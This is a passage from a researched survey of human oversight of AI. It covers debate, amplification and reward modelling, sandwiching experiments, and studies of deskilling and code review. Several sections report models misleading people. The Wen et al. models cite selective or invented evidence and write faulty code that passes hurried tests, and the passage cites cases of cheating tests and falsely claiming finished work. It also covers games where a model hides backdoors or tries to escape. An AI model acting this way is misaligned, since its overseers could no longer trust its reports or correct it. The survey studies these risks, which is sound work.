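Two years later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these tasks or take in enough information to judge a system that does them. A system would learn very slowly if its feedback were whether the economy grew over several years. It could instead be trained on a short-term measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but Christiano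 and colleagues feared that training it hard on this might lead it to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

The term "scalable oversight" is used for two problems: human feedback is expensive, and some work is too complex for any rater to follow. Developers can address the first by hiring more raters or choosing more carefully what to show them, but neither helps with the second. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces scalable oversight to both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" could just mean covering many cases. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) leaves the cost of feedback out of its definition, which concerns tasks too complex for people to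 understand and verify directly.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues proposed to build a judge out of a person and the AI system itself. Call the person H and the system X. Amplify^H(X) is the team made up of H and several copies of X, and training goes round a loop:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question, and H may ask several more.
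3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X learns to give that final answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
5. The loop starts again with the improved X.

For example, H might have to compare two designs for a city's transit system. H could ask which costs more, which serves passengers better and what might go wrong with each. The cost question divides into construction and maintenance, and the construction question might only require finding similar projects and their costs. H then decides how much weight to give each consideration, which is how human values enter the training.

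At first the model X answers at random, so the human H gets no help from it. X learns to copy the simple answers that H can give alone. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the work of a very large team of copies of H. To reduce H's workload, a second model learns to imitate how H divides questions and combines answers.

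The method depends on Amplify^H(X) being better than X alone in every round, though Christiano and colleagues thought an improvement of 10 percent would be enough. H never has to understand the whole problem, but must divide it usefully and combine the results correctly.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five kinds of algorithmic puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. X learned them almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers, which supports the machine learning part of the proposal. But a hand-written program took the place of H and divided every question. The researchers acknowledged that the experiment therefore did not test the assumption that people can divide up real tasks.

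### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, a model proposes an answer to a question and then argues both for and against it, and a human judge uses the arguments to choose an answer. Training rewards each side for winning. Suppose the question is whether a 300-page engineering report shows that a bridge is safe. One debater says it doesn't and points to a load calculation. The other defends the calculation, and they continue until they disagree only about a single figure. The judge checks that figure without reading the report.

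Debate deliberately gives a debater assigned to the wrong answer an incentive to mislead the judge, because the method is meant to bring out the best case for each side. It works only if the opponent can expose false claims in terms the judge understands and the judge then prefers the sound argument to the more persuasive one. It could fail if the debaters cooperated to deceive the judge, or if some positions were easier to argue whether or not they were true. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the human in debate as a passive judge who rules on what the debaters raise.

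Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, extends the usual method of training on human ratings. People first train an assistant to point out problems in a piece of work, by rating its criticisms. They then use its criticisms when they rate a more capable system, which can in turn help them evaluate the next one. Someone who has not read a long book can't tell whether a summary of it is accurate, but if the assistant says the summary gets the ending wrong, they can check by reading the last chapter. The method therefore depends on people being able to check criticisms they could not have made, and on the assistant raising the criticisms that matter.

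| Method | What the AI does | What the person does | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Answers smaller questions | Chooses the questions and combines the answers | Divide up a task that they could not do alone |
| Debate | Argues for opposing answers | Picks the winner | Recognise the sounder argument once the dispute is narrow |
| Recursive reward modelling | Criticises another system's work | Rates the work with this help | Tell a valid criticism from an invalid one |

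All three methods replace one judgement that is too hard with several that are supposed to be easier. According to Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, the methods assume that a single person can make each of these judgements clearly and correctly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) asks what an overseer should do if a system trained in one of these ways seems to be misbehaving. The training may have failed, or the system may be right about something the overseer cannot follow. Bainbridge's operator had the same difficulty deciding whether to overrule the computer.

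In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argued that researchers would have to study people to learn whether they can do what these methods require. They wrote that debate depends on how well people judge arguments, and that machine learning researchers lack the training to find that out by themselves. They proposed starting at once with experiments in which people played the AI debaters as well as the judge.

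### People and a chatbot in 2022

Researchers had trouble testing oversight because no AI system yet exceeded people's abilities across the board. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested a workaround she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results at the end. For instance, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

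Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot, and another 100 without it. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other worked on QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, and had five minutes per question, not enough to read the story. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

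| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best condition | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and much higher than they did by themselves, but it took effort. Many learned to trust the model on facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and background before asking the question itself, to avoid believing a wrong answer from the start. Others asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time, and looked for contradictions.

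The chatbot also made them more confident. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, so people who had slightly underrated their accuracy now overrated it. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38 to 75 percent and ended up close to actual accuracy. Bowman and colleagues found that 81 percent of the 84 pooled MMLU answers with the maximum possible confidence were right. About 16 of the 22 wrong pooled answers were therefore in this group, and anyone who double-checked only the less confident answers would have missed them.

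The experiment was small, with five participants per task. The results leave out one participant from each group who did far better than the rest without help (84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY). Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but these exclusions also removed the people the chatbot was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer of a more capable system would not have. Their accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves of the assisted work, though, so the feedback may not have taught them much.

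Bowman and colleagues showed that researchers could study scalable oversight with existing models. They called their method, chatting with the model, a trivial baseline and did not claim that it would be good enough for overseeing stronger systems. They also kept the model fixed, so it never learned from its users' mistakes.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a model does learn from people's judgements. They distinguished three rewards:

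- R* is what the developers want, such as a correct answer.
- R^human is the rating that a person gives, usually in a hurry.
- R^train is an automatic imitation of such ratings, which the training process maximises because asking people every time would cost too much.

Suppose raters tend to believe answers that quote evidence. R^train will then be higher for answers with quotations, and the model can raise its score by quoting more, whether or not the quotations support the answer. R^human may rise as well, because real raters have the same weakness, but R* need not rise.

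Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about QuALITY stories and another to write programs. The story model had two versions, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and the other on evaluations of this task. People then judged answers from before and after the training, without being told which was which. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, having read the model's argument for one of them. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

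| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements before training | Wrong judgements after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, evaluations of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models hardly became more correct, but evaluators approved their work more often and judged it less accurately. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for the stories and 18.3 for the programs. With the second story model, their judgments were less accurate than chance. The trained story models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests, and its code was harder to read.

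The programming result is explained by how Wen and colleagues rewarded the model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and it learned to pass the kind of check a hurried person would make. This reward was artificial, but its scores matched people's ratings almost as well as different people's ratings matched each other. The story models had more ordinary rewards, learned from human evaluations.

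The results show that ordinary training can lead models to mislead people without anyone intending it. A technique that had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even at the time, and the evaluators had no AI assistance, so the results do not show how often the most advanced models mislead people.

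The experiment is closer to the problem of 2016 than to that of 2018. People reading without a time limit had established the correct answers to the story questions, so the task was within human ability, and the feedback was poor only because the judges had too little time. If developers train a system on work that is beyond the judges' ability to assess, the same process could occur and no careful reader would be able to reveal it.

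### How large a gap can oversight cover?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using methods such as debate in production. Companies may not publish everything they do, but most of the public evidence so far comes from experiments. The methods are meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system, so their usefulness depends largely on how much stronger the system can be before supervision fails.

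In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models play games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, called Houdini. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge has to pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a flaw that Houdini has hidden in a program. In Wargames, the Guard tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

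They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. But a model that is 400 points stronger in general may have a larger or smaller advantage in a particular game. In Debate, judges did better when they were more capable, and the debaters' capability didn't make them harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. They were no better at hiding them.

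Engels and colleagues then considered overseeing a much stronger system in stages. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then checks the next, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Five checks that each succeed 90 percent of the time will all succeed only 59 percent of the time. Adding stages makes each gap smaller but creates more opportunities to fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game and the resulting chance of success, which fell as the gap between the first overseer and the final system widened. When the final system was 400 points stronger in general ability, the chance of success was 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who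 guessed would be right half the time.

These percentages are projections from single games, because no one ran the stages in sequence. The models were also told to deceive, and may have done it badly, so the 10 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance of catching a real system. The differences between the games are more informative, because they suggest that some forms of oversight may get better as models improve, while others get worse. No people took part, so the study did not test how well a human overseer would do.

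### Dividing the work between people and AI

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether human raters can still contribute when an AI rater is more accurate overall. The raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI rater, which searched the web, was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people and 80.6 percent for the majority view of several people.

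The AI rater also gave a confidence level, which was fairly reliable. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the human majority. Using people's ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When people also saw web evidence that the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent.

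Showing people more of the AI's work did not help them further. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that a rater given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance on the low-confidence sentences. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations improved from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

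One group saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, a rough version of debate. These raters did not rely too much on the AI, but they did no better than unaided raters and may have ignored the arguments. This is only weak evidence against debate, because the single round gave the debaters no chance to reply to each other.

The benefit of assistance did not last. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, unaided individuals were right 82.7 percent of the time on the full set. Evidence from the AI no longer improved ratings of the low-confidence sentences, and showing raters its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made those ratings worse. Help designed for beginners can evidently hinder people who have become skilled at the task.

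Dividing the work this way also leaves most of it unchecked, because people saw only the sentences the AI was unsure about. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the others, roughly three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best arrangement. Sending all those sentences to people would not have helped, since the AI was better at them on average. Jain and colleagues found a good way to use people who are less accurate than an AI system, but they tested it only on sentences that careful human raters could check, since those raters supplied the correct answers.

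### Errors in automated safety research

AI companies may soon need people to judge work that is much harder to check than a factual sentence. One widely discussed plan is to have AI systems do the research needed to make their successors safe. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this plan could produce a convincing but false assurance of safety even if the systems are not trying to sabotage the research.

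They distinguish research tasks with clear criteria from what they call fuzzy tasks, on which experts may reasonably disagree. People judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a photograph shows a bus, but make systematic errors on others, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Safety research contains many of these harder tasks because researchers cannot release a dangerous system to see whether it does harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. In other sciences, later experiments often correct bad judgements, as they did with the luminiferous ether, but safety researchers might discover a mistake only after a company has deployed the system.

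Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, the effect that Wen and colleagues measured. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike human ones or rely on arguments that people can't follow, and they can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

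Even sound studies can together lead to the wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20 percent chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how the system behaves, and there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the tests detect nothing. Then the system has about a 5 percent chance of passing all ten. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, because the copies have the same training.

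Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods of scalable oversight deal badly with this. Debate can reduce a deductive argument to one disputed step, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that depend on each other in ways nobody fully knows. A judge could be right about every finding and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Irving, who co-invented debate, is one of the paper's four authors.

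The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments of its own. As evidence that current systems already misreport their work, it cites the companies' own tests on especially hard tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Because these results include only errors the companies caught, they are little help in estimating how many go undetected.

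They think dividing up the work still helps as long as people can judge the parts better than the whole, but no one yet knows how far that is true of safety research. To find out, they suggest giving non-experts tasks that only experts can judge, much as Cotra had proposed, or having AI systems redo finished research whose results came out too late to be in their training data.

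## 2023 to 2026: skill loss and weak review in work done with AI

Many people now supervise AI on work they can judge themselves, or could until recently, so researchers can see whether findings from cockpits and control rooms also apply to AI. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Mica Endsley treated AI as automation of perceptual and cognitive tasks and expected the findings to apply. She thought the problems Bainbridge described would remain as long as people had to correct a system's mistakes, however engineers had produced its behaviour.

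### What Endsley added to Bainbridge

Endsley also described five new ironies. Most of them follow from machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data instead of rules an engineer wrote.

Bainbridge suggested that a computer should make decisions in a way its supervisor can follow. This is hard with machine learning, because there are no explicit rules to show the supervisor, and even the developers may not know which features of a situation the system relies on. Users have to work out from experience what the system can do, and often get it wrong. Retraining may then make what they have learned out of date.

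People can often make up for an unreliable system by paying more attention when they feel unsure. Endsley argued that AI makes this harder, because people judge their own awareness badly and a capable system gives them few reminders to doubt it. She cited a study of Tesla drivers in which 46 percent believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent said they had become more complacent. Both reports may be accurate, since a driver who isn't steering has more chance to look around but may also stop paying attention.

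She also doubted that a person can give an independent second opinion on a recommendation they have already seen. People tend to start from the system's answer and look for evidence that supports it, so a reviewer can adopt the system's bias.

Another of the ironies concerns language. People usually judge how far to trust information by its source, its age and whether it conflicts with anything else, but a chatbot removes these cues by blending many sources into one confident answer. In a test from early 2023, ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. Endsley expected developers to reduce such errors but thought the missing cues would remain a problem.

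Of Endsley's five ironies, the claim that AI is "still not that intelligent" has held up least well. She wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information it held and predict likely words. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its own research and development, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The other four ironies don't depend on AI being weak, and if Endsley is right, they get worse as AI improves.

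She offered more argument than new data, and noted that researchers had done little work on how AI affects its users' skills. Some have since begun to measure this.

### Colonoscopists with the AI switched off

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Because doctors can also work without the software, researchers can compare their unaided performance before and after they get used to it.

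Budzyń and colleagues made this comparison at four Polish centres in a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent for the colonoscopies they did without AI.

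The study was observational, with no random assignment of patients to the two periods. The reviewers point out that the mix of patients may have changed, the season may have made a difference, or detection may already have been falling. The whole comparison covers six months in one country. The study was also the only direct evidence of lost skill that the reviewers found in medicine.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

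| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after against before | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.76 to 1.12 | 0.79 to 1.34 |

An odds ratio below 1 means detection became less likely. The less experienced Norwegians appear to have improved by more than four percentage points, but their odds ratio is close to 1. Three of them, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

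The Norwegian trial was larger and planned in advance, but it doesn't settle the question. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate but includes a smaller one that would still matter to patients. The two studies also used different measures, and doctors used to AI might mainly miss the small growths that the Norwegian measure leaves out. The doctors may also have relied on the software to different degrees. In Norway, it did not significantly change what experienced doctors found while it was on, so they may have relied on it very little.

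Even if the Polish decline was real, it may have been a change of habit rather than the kind of skill loss that Bainbridge described. Three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may have recognised adenomas as well as ever but searched less thoroughly after getting used to a machine that pointed them out. A change of habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but detection rates alone can't distinguish the two.

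### Learning to program with help

Bainbridge worried that later generations might never acquire certain skills. Researchers can test this more easily than a slow loss of skill, because they can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) did so with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, they found that using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly more efficient on average.

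Reviewing an AI system's code depends heavily on reading and debugging. If developers learn less of both while the AI writes for them, they will be worse at checking what it writes. Because it used random assignment, this study is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, but only about learning something new. It doesn't show that experienced programmers lose what they already know, or that beginners who used AI fail to catch up later.

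Results from other experiments are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that AI help repeatedly raises performance on the task at hand while leaving people's later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The result varies a great deal with how people use the AI, and the paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning across society. It argues that companies and researchers can easily observe what people produce with AI but have much less information on whether the next generation is learning to work without it. A firm whose senior staff learned their trade before AI may therefore see good results for years, much like the plants Bainbridge described.

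In *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 120 articles by user interface designers, along with discussions on Reddit. Many of the designers were enthusiastic about handing repetitive work to AI, but some feared losing their critical skills. These opinions show concern about deskilling but don't measure it.

### Approval fatigue

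AI agents carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, for example by editing files and running commands. Developers often make agents ask the user's permission before certain actions. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, a problem called approval fatigue. Their sources include a 2026 post in which Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for its coding agent as a safer way to skip permission requests.

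The person approving an agent's requests is usually also the person who wants the task finished, so each request interrupts their own work. Monitoring is a control room operator's job, but the user of an agent also has to remember the overall plan, judge whether a step is safe and follow text that the agent produces faster than anyone can read it.

A company can easily count how many requests its users approve, but the figure reveals little about how carefully they read them. Let a be the share of requests that are acceptable and m the share of unacceptable ones that the user approves anyway. If the user never refuses an acceptable request, the approval rate is

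a + (1 − a)m.

When 98 percent of requests are acceptable and the rest are harmful, a careful user who lets through one in ten of the harmful requests approves 98.2 percent of all requests. A user who approves everything without reading lets through ten times as many harmful requests, but their approval rate is only 1.8 points higher. To tell the two users apart, the company needs to know which requests they should have refused.

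In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or concentrate on borderline cases, which requires some understanding of the system.

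### Checks that could not find the fault

In the older experiments, people usually missed errors because they didn't look at an instrument that would have revealed them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that people supervising a coding agent usually did look, but at the wrong things.

They gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with the agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct program, one with a fault that an automatic check caught, and one with a "silent" fault that passed the check. They warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. One program with a silent fault was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

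Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Evaluation of a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Evidence that could expose the fault | 35 |
| Recognition of the fault | 30 |
| Repair of the fault | 26 |

They repaired two more faults by other routes. Participants relied on the compulsory check alone in only six cases, so failure to attempt a review was not the main problem. Many reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. In five others, the participant had the evidence on the screen and misread it.

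Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying failures. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide, since people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Programming skill also mattered, which is a reason to take skill loss seriously. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

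After the first round, participants saw how their programs had done. In the second round, they fixed 51 percent of the silent faults, up from 28 percent. They chose their checks better and were better at recognising what they had found, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

Participants in the experiment may also have relaxed quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. This would fit the older theory that people learn from each success to pay less attention. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

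The tasks were short and the faults deliberate, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Success rates ranged from 8 percent on the hardest fault to 75 percent on the easiest, so a different selection of faults would have produced a different average. The experiment shows that reviewers miss faults in an agent's work, but it had no group reviewing code written by people, so it does not show that reviewers would have done better with a colleague's work.

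### More code for each reviewer

Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield studied pull requests in open-source AI projects for *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Pull requests are changes that programmers submit for others to review. The data covers 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with three quarters ending in June 2026.

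The amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183 percent. Among pull requests without detectable AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80 percent. The share was somewhat lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The exception was 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of these accounts' submissions in the later period, down from about half in early 2024. The fall was smaller in projects that stayed active throughout.

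The number of comments that human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell much more widely. By June 2026 it was 36 percent of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and 46 percent for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this decline as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention.

Reviewers may instead be working as hard as before on far more code. If contributors write 2.83 times as much code and reviewers make the same number of comments, comments per line fall to about 35 percent of the old level. That is close to the observed figure, though the two statistics cover somewhat different groups of people. Reviewers might also have less to say about a line of tidy, repetitive code. Whatever the reason, each line gets less human discussion, but only a count of the faults reviewers missed would show whether review has become less effective.

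### What the companies say about themselves

The leading AI companies' code is not public, so outsiders depend on what the companies and their staff choose to report. In statements that Bodkin and colleagues collected, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

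Some staff say they have stopped trying to keep up. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more, and that his colleagues are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who writes under the name roon, said staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first has produced. He said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing.

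These are individual remarks, chosen by researchers who want AI companies to submit to audits, and they don't show how common the practice is. The companies' published measurements don't show this either. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" a piece of work when Claude does most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves it. The person could do all of that without understanding the result.

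### Deliberate friction and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should give the overseer's mental needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. Some of their proposals add friction to make the user think before proceeding. An interface might prompt users to record their own decision before they see the agent's, which would prevent the anchoring that Endsley described. It might also prompt them to state the assumption their approval rests on.

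The details are likely to matter, since displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction changed nothing in the experiments by Skitka and colleagues. Writing down an answer first is harder to ignore, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users tend to dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. Developers who add such steps may therefore lose customers to competitors.

Other proposals reserve people's attention for the decisions that need it. An agent could take harmless actions without asking, leave routine checks to software and group related changes for a single review. This addresses the cause of approval fatigue more directly than asking people to concentrate. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are harmless, and an agent may find an unforeseen way to do damage with the permitted actions.

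Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, which approval rates don't measure. If a reviewer misses too many, the employer can give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may use the results to judge performance, and that reviewers may learn to find planted errors instead of real ones.

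To preserve skill, they want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Bainbridge proposed the same for plant operators, and the 1996 experiment in which participants briefly took back an automated task suggests that this practice can improve monitoring too. An employer would have to accept slower work while people practise. What they practise also matters, as Casner's pilots showed. A programmer who writes simple functions by hand may still not learn to find a fault in a large program.

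Mitchell and colleagues drew these measures from research on other kinds of automation and added a few of their own. They did not test the combined set on people supervising agents.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the people responsible for the code. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of an AI company's research and question the staff responsible for it, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. Between them, they must be able to explain every important aspect of the work's design, behaviour and history. They do not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the whole field lacks that knowledge.

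If the staff fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they have put the problem right. Repeated failures would bring wider suspensions. The auditors need only take a sample. If a share r of the company's projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If a quarter of projects are failing, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If 5 percent are failing, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. The method is therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding the one team that has lost track of something dangerous.

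Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to be more careful if their work might be audited, and cite research by Kathleen Mosier on people who feel accountable. But in her experiment with professional pilots, imposing accountability had no significant effect. The pause on releases may be a stronger incentive, because it gives managers a reason to allow time for reading.

No company has tried such an audit. It would require outside experts who know the company's systems well and don't depend on its goodwill, and few such people exist. A company racing competitors would also have to accept delays. Even a perfect result would show only that someone understood the work, which makes them more likely to notice a fault but doesn't guarantee that they will.

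### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirement, overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, override or disregard them, and stay alert to automation bias, a term that psychologists developed in studies of cockpits.

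The duty does not apply yet. The EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review.

Naming the bias may not help much by itself, since teaching Skitka's participants about it reduced only one of their two kinds of error. Overseers also need enough knowledge to recognise a bad output and enough time to examine it. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind contain little about whether people can realistically meet them at each decision. Gaube and colleagues, who wrote their framework partly in response to Article 14, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

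### Should AI do the reviewing?

All these measures are meant to improve human review, but AI systems could do most of the review instead. They can read every line as fast as other systems write it, and they don't get bored. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people missed 61 percent of the silent faults, and in the study by Jain and colleagues, an AI rater checked facts more accurately than individual people did. If a human reviewer adds delay and few corrections, a company may get safer code by spending the money on more automatic checks.

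Some developers are moving towards less human involvement in work done with AI. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, says the company is pushing towards a stage at which agents start most of the work and people step in only for exceptions. Lu and colleagues have set out a plan for automating AI research without human inspection, and the startup Recursive describes automated review to catch systems that cheat on their tasks.

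Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as a useful safeguard, but not as a substitute for human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. They note that Lu and colleagues and Recursive both acknowledge that safety is unsolved. Mitchell and colleagues add that the argument for doing without people often assumes future advances in making AI trustworthy that nobody has demonstrated.

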